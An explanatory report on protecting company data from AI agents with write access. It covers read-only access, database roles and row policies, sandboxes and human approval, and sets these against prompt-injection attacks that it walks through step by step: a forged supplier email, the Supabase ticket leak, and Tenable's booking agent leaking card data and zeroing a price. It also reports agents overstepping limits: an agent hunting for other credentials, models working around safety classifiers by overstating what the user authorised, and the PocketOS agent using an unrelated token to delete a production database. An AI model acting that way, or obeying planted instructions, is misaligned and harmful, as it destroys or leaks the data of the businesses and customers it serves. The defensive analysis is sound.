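# Read-only access, sandboxes, permissions and human approval as defences for AI agents that can change company data

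## What agents with write access do, and how they go wrong

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools in a loop, with or without a person watching. Companies first used agents mostly to look things up and answer questions. Many now also let them change records in databases, customer systems and cloud services. With that write access, a mistake or a deception can alter the data the business depends on. Companies usually guard the data by giving the agent read-only access, restricting it to particular tables, running it in a sandbox, or having a person approve its actions.

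A user states a task in ordinary language, and the software around the model sends it to the model with a description of each available tool. The model replies with a tool call, which is a request to a program, such as a database query, a file edit or an email. The software runs the call and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes its next call. This loop repeats until the task is done. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary. This request leads to an email search, a retrieval and a write to local storage.

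An agent connects to an outside system, such as a mailbox or database, through a connector, which is software that supplies the tools for using that system. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for describing tools to a model. The most important connectors here link to a system of record, the database a company treats as the authoritative account of its orders, payments, customers or staff. If that database shows an invoice as paid, nobody sends the money again, and a supplier who complains has to convince the company that the record is wrong.

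### From answering questions to changing records

DAPLab, a data-management research group at Columbia University, uses taxes to illustrate what changes when an agent can write data. An agent that reports taxes can produce a wrong estimate, whereas one that files them overwrites earlier filings and submits legally binding documents. Ang, Huang and colleagues point out in the group's position paper, *Agentic Data Environments*, that each step of the filing is both a data write and a consequential action. Unlike a wrong estimate, which a reader can discard, a wrong filing may already have led to a penalty by the time anyone looks at it.

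One web request from an agent can start business logic on a server, which launches background jobs, calls other companies' services, writes files and changes the database. The agent's own log may record only one call even though half a dozen systems have changed. Security engineers use the term "blast radius" for everything that one wrong action can damage. On a shared system of record, this includes people who never used the agent. DAPLab cites PocketOS, where a coding agent deleted the company's production database with one call.

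### An accounts agent and two failures

An accounts agent at a company with a few hundred suppliers might read supplier emails and an invoices table, update payment status and supplier bank details, and send notices. In a routine case, a supplier emails to ask about an overdue invoice. The agent looks up the invoice, finds that the payment has cleared, marks the invoice paid and notifies the supplier.

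In failure A, an attacker sends an email that looks like another routine query. It contains an instruction, meant for whatever software reads the mailbox, to replace a real supplier's bank details with the attacker's. The agent makes the change, and the next payment run sends the supplier's money to the attacker.

Failure B is a mistake by the agent, with no attacker involved. When a payment to Marlow Print clears, the agent confuses that supplier with Marlow Paints and marks a Marlow Paints invoice as paid. Marlow Paints doesn't get its money, and Marlow Print's invoice stays open, so the company may well pay that invoice twice.

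Both failures end in a correctly formatted write to a table the agent is allowed to change. The attacker in failure A can try again with new wording, and failure B recurs whenever two records look alike and the agent does not check.

### Four reasons for a dangerous action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about permissions in the company's coding agent, gives four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. One, illustrated by Failure A, is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads, and the agent follows them.

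Another is what Anthropic calls an honest mistake, where the agent misjudges what its action will affect, for instance by mistaking a shared resource for a test one. Failure B, a hallucinated action, is a mistake of this kind. The agent acts on something it made up or got wrong, such as a record, an identifier or which database it is working in. In a closely similar case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked the agent to cancel "my job". The agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though the job could have belonged to someone else.

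An agent overreaches when it tries to serve the user's goal but does something the user didn't authorise. Anthropic calls this "overeager behavior". In one logged case, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other credentials. The accounts agent would overreach if someone asked it to tidy up the unmatched invoices and it deleted them all.

That leaves the misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in the same post that it did not see this in practice. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which gives pre-release test results and is dated 1 September, describes some borderline cases. In fewer than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored internally, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Anthropic judged that the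 model was trying to finish the user's task, so these cases are overreach rather than misalignment. For Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model is much less likely than its recent predecessors to act outside its limits.

The categories overlap. Anthropic counts the deletion of remote code branches after a misread instruction as overeagerness, but it could also be called a mistake. The distinction still matters for defence because, of these causes, only prompt injection leaves hostile text for a filter to find. An overreaching agent's reasoning looks like sensible problem-solving, and in failure B every email is genuine. Blocking the action works whatever the cause, provided that a person or an automated check recognises the action as wrong.

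### Why a model cannot reliably tell data from instructions

A conventional program receives its instructions as code, separate from its data, and a well-written one never executes the data. A language model receives everything as one run of text, including the user's request, the tool descriptions and the body of an email. Training can make the model more likely to follow the user's instructions than instructions in a tool result, but an attacker can search for phrasing that defeats this learned tendency.

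Developers also cannot simply train a model to disregard every instruction from outside. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that agents depend on such instructions to work at all. Tool documentation, for example, is meant to change an agent's behaviour. An agent summarising a software issue may find that the issue depends on another and reasonably decide to read both. Whether an instruction is a helpful adjustment or an attack depends on where it came from and how far it changes the task.

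Web browsers face a similar problem, since every page loads code from elsewhere. They manage it because each script comes from a known address and runs under strict restrictions. An agent has no reliable record of where an instruction came from and no hard limit on what that instruction can affect. If a check blocks unauthorised access 99% of the time, an attacker can target the other 1%. The same researchers think a provable defence built on a probabilistic model is "perhaps impossible", and they look to deterministic information from outside the model.

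Suppliers do change banks and announce it by email, and updating the record is part of the accounts agent's job. A forged notice can match a genuine one word for word, so the agent may not be able to tell them apart by reading them. Only a check outside the email, such as calling the supplier on the phone number already on file, can show whether the notice is genuine.

### Three conditions for data theft

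According to the programmer Simon Willison, prompt injection can lead to stolen data when an agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. In *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, he applied this test to the connector for Supabase, a hosted database service. The security firm General Analysis had described how a planted support ticket could lead a developer's agent to copy private records to where the attacker could read them. Such attacks usually need a user to combine several connectors, but the Supabase connector met all three conditions by itself. Removing any one condition stops the attack, and the connector's read-only mode prevents the agent from sending data out through database writes.

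The accounts agent meets every condition because it holds invoices and bank details, reads mail from anybody, and sends notices. Failure A requires only untrusted content and a writable table, because the attacker wants a record changed and no private data has to leave the company.

Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy security chief, starts a risk review in the guide *Zero risk isn't the job* by asking what untrusted content an agent takes in. If there is none, Clinton puts the agent-specific risk near zero. That is fair for failure A but underestimates the risk of failure B, because an agent that never saw an outside email could still confuse Marlow Print with Marlow Paints.

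### How often current models follow planted instructions

Model developers now publish how often prompt injection attacks succeed, and the rates depend heavily on how hard the tester tries. The Fable 5.1 card reports results on a benchmark from the security-testing firm Gray Swan, with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks that had worked across several models in public competitions. Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 0.1% of the time on a single try and 1.0% of the time within 15 tries. The 15-try rate was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% for most of the others. The comparison is not quite even, because Anthropic's models ran with blocking classifiers and the other developers' models ran on public endpoints that may or may not have had extra safeguards. Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came when it was operating a graphical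 screen. In tool use, the setting closest to the accounts agent, the rate was 0.0%.

Attackers succeed more often when they can retry. Attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.4% of the time on one try and 4.8% of the time within 15. Fifteen fully independent tries would give about 5.8%, so each further try added, on average, nearly as much to the attacker's chance of success as the first.

These attacks come from a fixed list, and such lists quickly become outdated. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), a July report on an automated attacker, states that the company's latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests. Anthropic therefore also tested Fable 5.1 with Shade, a Gray Swan tool that refines its attacks against the test scenarios themselves, with 200 attempts at each. Some runs added probes, which check tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them.

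| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Successful attempts, no probes | Successful attempts, extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Shade, coding (40 scenarios) | 9.26% | 2.05% with probes |
| Stronger Shade attacker, same coding scenarios | 56.87% | 12.80% with probes |
| Shade, graphical computer use (14 scenarios) | 0.07% | 0.07% with probes |
| Browser attacks written against an older model (110 scenarios, 10 tries each) | 2.64% | 0% with probes and an action classifier |

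In the coding tests, Anthropic's cybersecurity filter rerouted many of Fable 5.1's requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and every successful attack came through that model. Fable 5.1 itself answered 2,826 requests from the stronger attacker and followed none of the planted instructions. Customers, however, get the product with the rerouting included. The same attacker succeeded in 90.93% of attempts on the newer Opus 5, and some of those successes were against Opus 5 itself. Anthropic calls the test deliberately permissive, because real attackers rarely know the deployment and risk detection with each try. That is less reassuring for an accounts mailbox, because anyone can write to it and an attacker whose attempt fails has only wasted one email.

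Later releases have improved at resisting prompt injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports similar or better results than Opus 5 on every injection test it includes. Pogorelec (2026) describes a comparable gain in Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive work of the kind common in accounts departments, in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*. Anthropic announced the successor to Fable 5.1, previously its newest flagship, on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

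OpenAI reported 99.99% robustness in October against attacks that a user types, but 97.13% against attacks that arrive in outside content, a failure rate of roughly one in 35, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in the previous generation. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks from the security vendor PromptArmor, records successful attacks on frontier models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding such attacks, but its result fits the developers' own numbers. Their reported failure rates are low and falling, but none of these companies reports zero on every test.

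### Where each defence acts

Christodorescu and colleagues sort protections into those that harden the model, those that constrain the system around it and those that involve the user. Read-only access, sandboxes, permissions and human approval belong to the last two groups. They are designed on the assumption that the model will sometimes choose the wrong action, and each applies at a different stage of a tool call.

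An administrator sets up read-only access before the agent starts work, either by giving the connector an account or mode that cannot write or by leaving the writing tools off the list that the model receives. Clinton recommends the same approach for single actions, so that a company afraid of losing its production database would remove the delete tool.

When an agent sends a query, the database checks whether the agent's account has permission for that table, and sometimes for the row or column, then runs or refuses the query. An administrator could let the accounts agent update payment status but bar it from the bank details.

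A process sandbox uses the operating system to limit which files and network addresses the program running the loop can reach, regardless of what the model outputs. Some companies apply a similar idea to the records themselves. They let the agent change a data branch, which is an isolated version of the database, and then merge the branch into production or discard it.

An approval gate pauses the agent when the model proposes a tool call, and the call runs only after a person allows it. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model makes most of these decisions instead and hands them back to a person after repeated refusals.

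## Read-only access

Read-only access lets an agent look up records but not change them. Companies use the term for several arrangements of very different strength. The weakest relies only on an instruction in the prompt not to make changes, while in the strongest, the database rejects any change the agent attempts.

| Where the limit sits | What enforces it | What happens when the agent sends a write |
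|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | Only the model's own compliance | The write runs |
| Planning mode or shorter tool list | The agent's software | The call fails, unless a general-purpose tool can do the same thing |
| Connector setting | The connector, sometimes with a restricted database account | The writing tool is missing, or the database returns an error |
| Read-only transaction | The database, as long as the session keeps the setting | The database returns an error |
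| Role without write rights, or a replica | The database, whatever the session requests | The database returns an error |

### Instructions in the prompt

A developer can tell the agent in its prompt not to change anything. Models mostly comply, but no other component enforces the instruction. If the agent sends an update anyway, the connector passes it on and the database runs it. Text that an attacker has planted in material the agent reads may override the instruction. Some honest mistakes can also defeat it. For example, an agent told not to change the production database can still do so if it mistakes the database for a test copy.

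In *Safe data access*, a guide from Agno, which makes software for building agents, the sample agent's prompt includes the words "You cannot write". The agent's database connection also starts transactions as read-only by default, and the agent logs in with an account that has no write rights. Agno treats only the account's rights and the ownership of tables as the security boundary.

### Planning modes and shorter tool lists

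Many coding agents have a planning mode, in which the agent studies a problem and proposes changes before making any. Replit promised its users one in 2025, as Tessl reported. Products differ in how firmly they enforce the mode, and so do versions of the same product. In *What Actually Is Claude Code’s Plan Mode?*, Ronacher (2025) found that plan mode in Anthropic's coding agent consisted mostly of extra prompt text telling the model to make no edits. The model still had its file-writing tools and used one to write the plan.

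According to Anthropic's documentation from November 2026, Claude Code now blocks edits until the user approves its plan, except in interactive terminal sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass permission checks. The agent can still run shell commands while it plans, and by default a second model reviews them. If that review is unavailable or switched off, the user must approve any command outside a built-in read-only set. Shell commands can change databases as well as files, so the safety of company data during planning depends on these checks.

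Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode* describes a version made for data work. While planning, the company's desktop coding agent can run only the SQL statements SELECT, SHOW and DESCRIBE, which retrieve data or describe its structure. Continue's *What is Plan mode?* describes a coding assistant whose built-in tools can only read in this mode, but every MCP tool remains available. A database connector that can write can therefore still do so unless someone restricts it separately.

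A planning mode is read-only until the user accepts the plan. In Snowflake's product, one click on a "Build" button restores full access and starts the work. If text planted by an attacker has influenced the plan, the agent makes the harmful change after that click, with the user's apparent consent.

Removing write tools from the model's tool list sets a more lasting limit. If the model calls a removed tool, the agent's software has nothing to run and returns an error. This works well for narrow tools, such as one that deletes a customer record, but achieves little if the list still includes a shell or a tool that runs any SQL statement.

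### Labels on tools

An agent's software can shorten a tool list automatically only if it can identify which tools write data. Connectors built to the Model Context Protocol can label their tools, including with a "read-only hint". The software should treat any unlabelled tool as able to modify and destroy data. The Model Context Protocol specification (2025) requires the software to treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted connector.

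The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) explained in a March blog post that a connector can label a tool read-only and still delete the user's files. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, had asked during the design how software could use a label it couldn't trust. The designers compromised by calling every label a hint and letting each developer decide how much weight to give it. The maintainers suggest using labels for decisions such as when to ask the user for confirmation, but they recommend network controls, sandboxes and authorisation checks for guarantees. In practice, most software treats a connector as trusted once it is installed, and many connectors have no labels.

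Even an accurate label can't fully describe a tool's risk. A tool that searches email may be harmless alone but dangerous if the agent also has a tool that sends data out. Whether a tool that runs SQL can write data or only read it may depend on the database account it uses.

### Connector settings

Some connectors have a read-only switch. According to the documentation published with Supabase's connector code, its switch runs every SQL query as a read-only database user and disables eleven other tools, including those that pause a project or deploy new server code. A restricted database account alone would not stop those tools, because they act on the hosting service rather than on tables.

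The developer has to turn on read-only mode by adding a parameter to the Supabase connector's web address. Supabase recommends this, and its dashboard fills in the parameter. The basic address in the setup instructions leaves it out, though, so an agent that connects through that address can change data.

GitHub offers a similar mode for its code-hosting service. According to GitHub's guide, quoted in Classmethod's *Use GitHub MCP in Read-only mode* (2026), the mode overrides every other setting, so write tools stay disabled even when a user explicitly requests them. The protocol's maintainers say about 17% of users enable it. Some connectors' read-only settings have let writes through, so an administrator should attempt a harmless write before relying on one.

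### Read-only transactions

A transaction is a group of operations that a database completes or abandons as a unit. PostgreSQL, the open-source database that Supabase hosts, lets a session declare a transaction read-only. According to PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION* page, the agent then cannot insert, update or delete rows in ordinary tables. It also cannot create, alter or drop tables, or change anyone's permissions. The agent can still write to temporary tables, and the manual warns that the database may still write some data to disk, but neither exception endangers a company's invoices.

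A bigger problem is that an agent that writes its own SQL can override the setting. An administrator can make read-only the default for a session, but the session can still make an individual transaction read-write. The default works well against mistakes, because an agent that has confused two suppliers has no reason to change the transaction's mode. However, an attacker who controls the agent could use it to change the mode and then alter data.

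### Database roles and replicas

A database role is an account with a defined set of rights. If a role has no right to change any table, the database returns an error for every attempted change, and the role can't grant itself the missing right. This holds regardless of the prompt or the connector the agent uses.

However, the restriction applies to the role, and an agent may be able to log in as a different one. The agent in Anthropic's log that searched for other credentials might have done this. An agent that can reach an administrator's password can use it to gain write access.

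A replica is a copy of the database that continuously receives changes from the primary server. Companies often use replicas for reports, which makes them a natural place to connect an agent. According to PostgreSQL's *Hot Standby* documentation, every connection to a replica is read-only. Sessions cannot write even to temporary tables, and trying to switch read-only mode off causes an error. If the primary fails and the replica takes over, existing sessions stay connected and can begin to write, so an agent on a replica should still use a role without write rights.

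*Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025) describes an attack that a read-only database role stops. A merchant hides an instruction to delete the users table in the product description for a matcha tea. An agent summarising products reads the description and deletes the table. With a read-only role, the deletion fails, but the agent can still write its summary because summarising doesn't require write access.

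### The Supabase demonstration

Theft of data is harder to prevent, because the agent has to read the data to do its work. General Analysis's 2025 demonstration, which Willison recounts, used a support system that stored customers' tickets in a Supabase database. A developer worked on that database through Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The agent held a high-privilege key called "service_role", which is exempt from the database's rules on who may see which rows. The attack ran in this order:

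1. An attacker files a support ticket. Part of its text is an instruction for the developer's agent to fetch a table of integration tokens, which are secret keys to other services.
2. The developer asks the agent to list the latest tickets.
3. The agent reads the ticket and follows the planted instruction.
4. The agent reads the token table, which its key allows.
5. The agent inserts the tokens into the ticket as a new message.
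6. The attacker opens the ticket and reads the tokens.

The developer made an ordinary request, and the agent's key permitted both the read and the write. Read-only mode blocks the write, but every earlier step still works.

| Step | With a read-only connector | With a read-only connector and an email or web tool |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker plants text in a ticket | Still possible | Still possible |
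| The agent reads the ticket | Still possible | Still possible |
| The agent reads the tokens | Still possible | Still possible |
| The agent writes the tokens into the ticket | Blocked | Blocked |
| The attacker receives the tokens | Only if a person passes them on | Possible, because the agent can send them directly |

Most coding agents can send data out because they can run shell commands. The MCP maintainers warn that a single planted instruction can make an agent with unrestricted shell access leak data. They cite a demonstration in which researchers combined a malicious calendar event, a calendar connector and a tool that runs code on the user's machine. The attack did not require writing to any database.

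Stolen integration tokens can also let an attacker change data elsewhere, because each token gives its holder some access to another service, and that may include write access. An agent with read-only access to one database may therefore expose a token that lets an attacker alter records in another.

### Supabase's reply and current advice

A Supabase engineer responded on the programming forum Hacker News in July 2025. A few weeks earlier, the company had started encouraging read-only mode in its documentation and wrapping query results in text that discouraged the model from obeying instructions inside them. In its tests, the published attacks stopped working, even against a small model, Claude Haiku 3.5. The engineer still called prompt injection "generally an unsolved problem" and complained that General Analysis had not followed the company's disclosure process. Another commenter objected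 to the word "discourage" and asked how to explain to a security team that the best available protection was a polite request to the model.

Supabase gave a fuller answer in September in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025). It knew of no customer who had lost data through the connector. It also disputed that the connector bypasses row-level security, the database's rules on who may see which rows, but acknowledged that the agent in the demonstration had operated with higher privileges. Both descriptions are accurate, because the database kept enforcing its rules but they did not apply to the key the agent was using. The distinction would not reduce the harm to a company whose tokens had leaked.

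Supabase agreed with its critics on the main point. It had introduced read-only mode because most people worry that a model will delete or modify their data, but it named prompt injection as the top concern even with that mode on. Its warnings around query results, and its experiments with models that detect dangerous content, had reduced the risk but not eliminated it. The company concluded that developers should never connect agents directly to production data. The post's author first wanted to dispute the demonstration's setup, but came to accept that many people who build software with AI have no separate test database and work on the live one.

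In its current documentation, Supabase advises developers to connect the agent to a development project with invented or obfuscated data, and to turn on read-only mode if they must use real data. It also advises them to restrict the connector to one project, enable only the groups of tools they need, and review each tool call before it runs. Supabase advises against giving the connector to customers, because the connector operates with the developer's permissions. Neon, another hosted database company, likewise recommends a development copy, anonymised data, few tools that can change data, and read-only mode.

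This is sound advice for building software, but it doesn't help a company whose agent must work on its system of record. An agent can't use invented data to tell a supplier whether an invoice has cleared. Supabase intends the connector only for development and testing, so the company would need another way to connect its accounts agent.

### Harms that need no write

A query can call functions stored in the database as well as retrieve rows. By default, PostgreSQL puts a function in the category that can do anything, including modify the database, according to *Function Volatility Categories* in its documentation. A filter that checks only whether a statement begins with SELECT would therefore let some writes through. Read-only transactions and replicas stop a function from changing the local tables, but not everything else it might do. The replica documentation warns that functions can still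 write to remote databases and perform other operations outside the database. If a company has a function that sends a payment request to its bank, a read-only agent with permission to call that function could send money. An administrator has to decide which functions the agent may call, as well as which tables it may read.

Reading also uses database capacity. On the primary server, a long query can delay an administrator who needs to remove or restructure the table it is reading. A replica takes most of this work off the primary, but its queries compete for resources with incoming changes. The replica must then either cancel slow queries or fall behind the primary. A common remedy is to delay the cleanup of old rows on the primary, but this can make its tables grow. These problems predate agents, but an agent can make them worse by rerunning a badly written query each time it fails. Time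 limits on queries help, as does using a replica that no customer-facing service depends on.

A correct query can still disclose private information. Summers and colleagues point to rules that limit how organisations combine and publish records. One US standard for public reports requires each published group to contain at least three people. An agent could violate this standard without changing any records or reading any rows it wasn't permitted to read. If it divided a table of individuals into groups and one group had a single member, the report could reveal that person's details to anyone who saw it.

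An agent with read-only access can still give wrong answers, and a person who trusts them may make the change that the agent could not. Replicas add another source of error because they lag behind the primary. The lag is often short, but according to PostgreSQL's manual, delays of many hours can be acceptable on replicas used for long reports. An agent that reads such a replica in the afternoon may list an invoice paid that morning as unpaid, and a clerk who relies on the list may pay it again. Showing the time of the latest data in the report would at least give the clerk a reason to check.

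### The accounts agent without write access

Suppose the company gives its accounts agent a database role that can read invoices and supplier records but not change them. In failure A, the agent reads the forged email and tries to replace the supplier's bank details. The database rejects the change, so the next payment goes to the real supplier.

The agent still sends notices to suppliers, so the attacker could plant an instruction telling it to email out other suppliers' bank details. The agent might also list the forged bank account among the day's routine changes for a clerk to enter. If the clerk enters it without phoning the supplier, the fraud succeeds because the clerk has permission to make the change.

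In failure B, the agent confuses Marlow Print with Marlow Paints and tries to mark the wrong invoice as paid. The database rejects this update too. The agent may still tell Marlow Paints that its money has been sent, or tell the clerk to close the invoice. The clerk will repeat the mistake if they copy the agent's answer without opening the payment record, where they would probably notice the mismatch.

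Read-only access also blocks every correct update. The agent can't mark an invoice paid when a payment clears, or record the new account when a supplier really does change banks. Summers and colleagues list invoice processing, tax filing and supply chain coordination among the business tasks that inherently change a database. A read-only agent is still useful for finding an invoice and drafting a reply, but a clerk has to make the entry.

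### Work that needs only reading

Many tasks only require an agent to read data and produce an answer or a proposal. Agno's guide describes most questions people ask data agents as read-only. An analyst may want sales by region, a manager may want to know which invoices are overdue, and a developer may need to learn how tables fit together before changing them. For these jobs, giving the agent a role without write rights removes the risk that it will alter tables, with almost no loss of usefulness.

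Whether read-only access is enough depends on what else the agent can reach. An agent that analyses internal sales figures, reads nothing written by outsiders and can't send messages presents little risk of data theft. If it also reads customers' emails and can fetch web pages, it can leak anything its role can see, so the company should keep secrets and personal data out of that role's reach. People who use the agent's answers need a way to check them, such as a link to the underlying records, especially before they move money.

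When only some of the work involves writing to the database, Agno suggests dividing it among agents. An analyst agent answers questions using a read-only role. A separate engineer agent can read the source data but write only to its own area of the database, and a coordinating agent has no database access. This arrangement suits summary tables and other derived data, but not invoices, because the accounts agent has to update the company's own records. The company has to grant that agent rights table by table, and sometimes column by column, so that it can mark an invoice paid but can't change a supplier's bank details.

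## Permissions on tables, rows and columns

An agent that has to change some records rarely needs to change them all. Most systems of record run on databases that let an administrator limit an account's changes to certain tables, and to certain columns or rows within them. The details below are for PostgreSQL, but most large databases offer something similar.

### How a database decides

Every connection to PostgreSQL uses a role. A new role can do very little with existing tables until an administrator grants it rights. Each grant specifies an operation, a table and the role that receives it. SELECT reads rows, INSERT adds them, UPDATE changes them and DELETE removes them. A table's owner holds every right on it and can drop it. A superuser bypasses permission checks, so an agent should never log in as either an owner or a superuser.

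To run a statement that marks invoice 4107 as paid, a PostgreSQL role needs SELECT permission on the invoice number column, which the statement reads to find the row, and UPDATE permission on the status column, which it changes. If the role lacks either permission, the database returns an error and changes nothing.

A grant can cover a whole table or only the columns it lists. A table-wide grant includes every column, even those added later. Administrators sometimes grant UPDATE on a whole table and then revoke it for one sensitive column. In PostgreSQL the revocation has no effect, because the table-wide grant still covers that column. They have to grant UPDATE on only the permitted columns instead.

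To use row-level security, an administrator switches it on for a table and writes policies, which are conditions that the database checks for each row. One kind of condition limits which existing rows a role can read or change, and another limits what a row may contain after the change. A policy can't give a role access that its grants don't allow. If no policy applies to a role, the table appears empty to that role.

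A missing grant produces an error, but a row policy hides rows without one. If the agent tries to update a hidden row, the statement succeeds and the database reports that it changed zero rows. An agent that ignores the count may tell a supplier that an invoice is closed when it is still open.

### Grants for the accounts agent

Suppose the company decides that clerks will handle changes of bank account and leaves the rest of the invoice work to the agent. Four grants are enough:

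```sql
GRANT SELECT ON invoices TO accounts_agent;
GRANT UPDATE (status) ON invoices TO accounts_agent;
GRANT SELECT (id, name, email) ON suppliers TO accounts_agent;
GRANT SELECT (id, payee, amount, cleared_on) ON payments TO accounts_agent;
```

The agent can read invoices and change one column in them. It can look up a supplier's name and email address and see which payments have cleared. It can't add or delete rows, and it can't read or change the column that holds suppliers' bank details.

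These grants stop failure A, since the role can't update the bank details. The agent can't read them either, so planted text can't make it email other suppliers' bank details to an attacker. A clerk then has to enter every genuine change of bank details, but somebody should be phoning the supplier before such a change anyway.

An attacker can still exploit the rights the agent does have. A dishonest supplier could plant text that makes the agent set one of the supplier's own paid invoices back to open, and the next payment run would pay it again. Row-level security can prevent this:

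```sql
ALTER TABLE invoices ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY read_all ON invoices FOR SELECT TO accounts_agent
  USING (true);
CREATE POLICY close_only ON invoices FOR UPDATE TO accounts_agent
  USING (status = 'open') WITH CHECK (status = 'paid');
```

The agent can now read every invoice, but the only change it can make is to mark open ones as paid. The clerks' roles need their own policies, or the clerks will see no rows in the table.

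| What the agent tries to do | Grants | Row policy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a supplier's bank account (failure A) | Refuse | Not reached | Error |
| Delete all unmatched invoices | Refuse | Not reached | Error |
| Reopen a paid invoice | Allow | Excludes the row | No rows changed |
| Mark a Marlow Paints invoice paid after a payment to Marlow Print (failure B) | Allow | Allow | Wrong record saved |

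Permissions don't stop failure B because the wrong update has the same form as the agent's correct ones. The invoice is open, the new status is "paid", and the agent is allowed to write to that column. An administrator can reduce the damage, for example with a policy that restricts the agent to invoices below a certain amount. To catch the mistake, the database would need a rule on how the agent derived the new status, such as a requirement for a matching payment.

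### The confused deputy

Database permissions are granted to the role that sends a statement, but that role may be carrying out someone else's request. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Android phones, where an app without permission to see the user's location got the location through the system settings app, which had that permission.

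Outsiders can easily put an agent in this position if it reads their text. Ji and colleagues tested a smart-home agent that took orders from the owner and messages from guests. A guest's message could get the agent to open the front door, even when the model had been trained to resist planted instructions. The researchers also found the problem when an agent with few rights sends a request to one with more. In failure A, the sender of the forged email has no account on the company's database and doesn't need one, because the agent has one.

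Shared service accounts make database permissions less effective. Many business applications connect all their users to the database through a single role, and the application checks who may do what. If a company connects its agent through that role, the agent gets the combined rights of every user without the application's checks. A policy that shows each clerk only their own region's invoices can't be enforced, because every request arrives under the same role. The database log also records only that role, so it can't be used to trace a request to a particular user.

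A connector can pass on the identity of the person using the agent, either by logging in under a separate role for each user or by recording the user's name in a session setting that the row policies read. An agent that writes its own SQL can change the session setting, just as it can change a read-only default. Separate roles are safer, but they don't prevent failure A. If a clerk with the right to change bank details asks the agent to work through the mailbox, the agent has the clerk's rights when it opens the forged email.

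Some credentials bypass row-level security, as the key in the Supabase demonstration did. PostgreSQL exempts superusers, any role that an administrator has marked as exempt and, by default, the table's owner. Views can also expose restricted data. A view is a saved query that looks like a table, and by default PostgreSQL runs it with the rights of the view's owner. If a supplier report built as a view includes bank details and every role can read it, the agent can read those details too. An administrator can find such gaps by logging in with the agent's credentials and trying the actions that its permissions are supposed to prevent.

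### Tenable's booking agent

In December 2025, the security company Tenable tested an AI agent whose permissions were broader than its job required. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes how its researchers built a travel agent that served customers with no employee involved. They built it in Copilot Studio, a Microsoft product for making agents without writing code. They then filled a file in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, with invented customers and card numbers.

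The agent had three permissions on this data: to create a reservation, to get one to send the customer a summary, and to update one when the customer changed the dates or number of guests. Tenable also gave it restrictive instructions meant to keep it behaving responsibly. The agent at first refused to list its tools, but it listed them all when the request was reworded.

The researchers had chosen an action called "get item" over one called "get items", expecting it to limit each customer to one reservation. When a tester asked for several reservation numbers, the agent used the action several times and returned other customers' records, including their card details. A tester then had the agent change the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0, which it could do because the update permission covered every field in the reservation.

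Letting the agent update only the dates and the number of guests would have blocked that price change, whatever the agent had been talked into. Tenable recommends limiting writes to specific fields, even if a company has to split up its data store to do so. Limiting updates would not be enough by itself, because the agent also creates reservations. If it sets the price when it creates one, a customer could try to talk it into a free trip. It would be safer for the booking system to take the price from a list that the agent can't edit.

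Preventing the card leak required a limit on which rows the agent could read. Withholding the card field would have protected the card numbers but still exposed strangers' names and travel plans. The data store would have had to identify the customer making each request and return only that customer's rows. The booking agent was a confused deputy, because it could read every reservation while its customers were entitled to read only their own.

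Tenable sells security products for AI systems and built the agent it attacked, so the test can't show how many real agents share these flaws. But the test uses the product's ordinary actions, and it is easy to grant "update" by mistake when the job needs only "update two fields".

### The PocketOS deletion

Permissions on the production database also do nothing if the agent can reach the storage underneath it. PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to run their reservations, payments and customer records. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the loss of its database in a long post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On the afternoon of Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent in the editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, the company's test environment. According to Crane, events ran as follows:

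1. The agent hit a credential mismatch in staging.
2. It set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a block of storage at the hosting company Railway.
3. It looked for an API token, which is a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token for adding and removing web domains.
4. It sent Railway a single request to delete the volume, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation.
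5. The volume held the production database, and the backups that PocketOS could see disappeared with it.

The deletion took nine seconds. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

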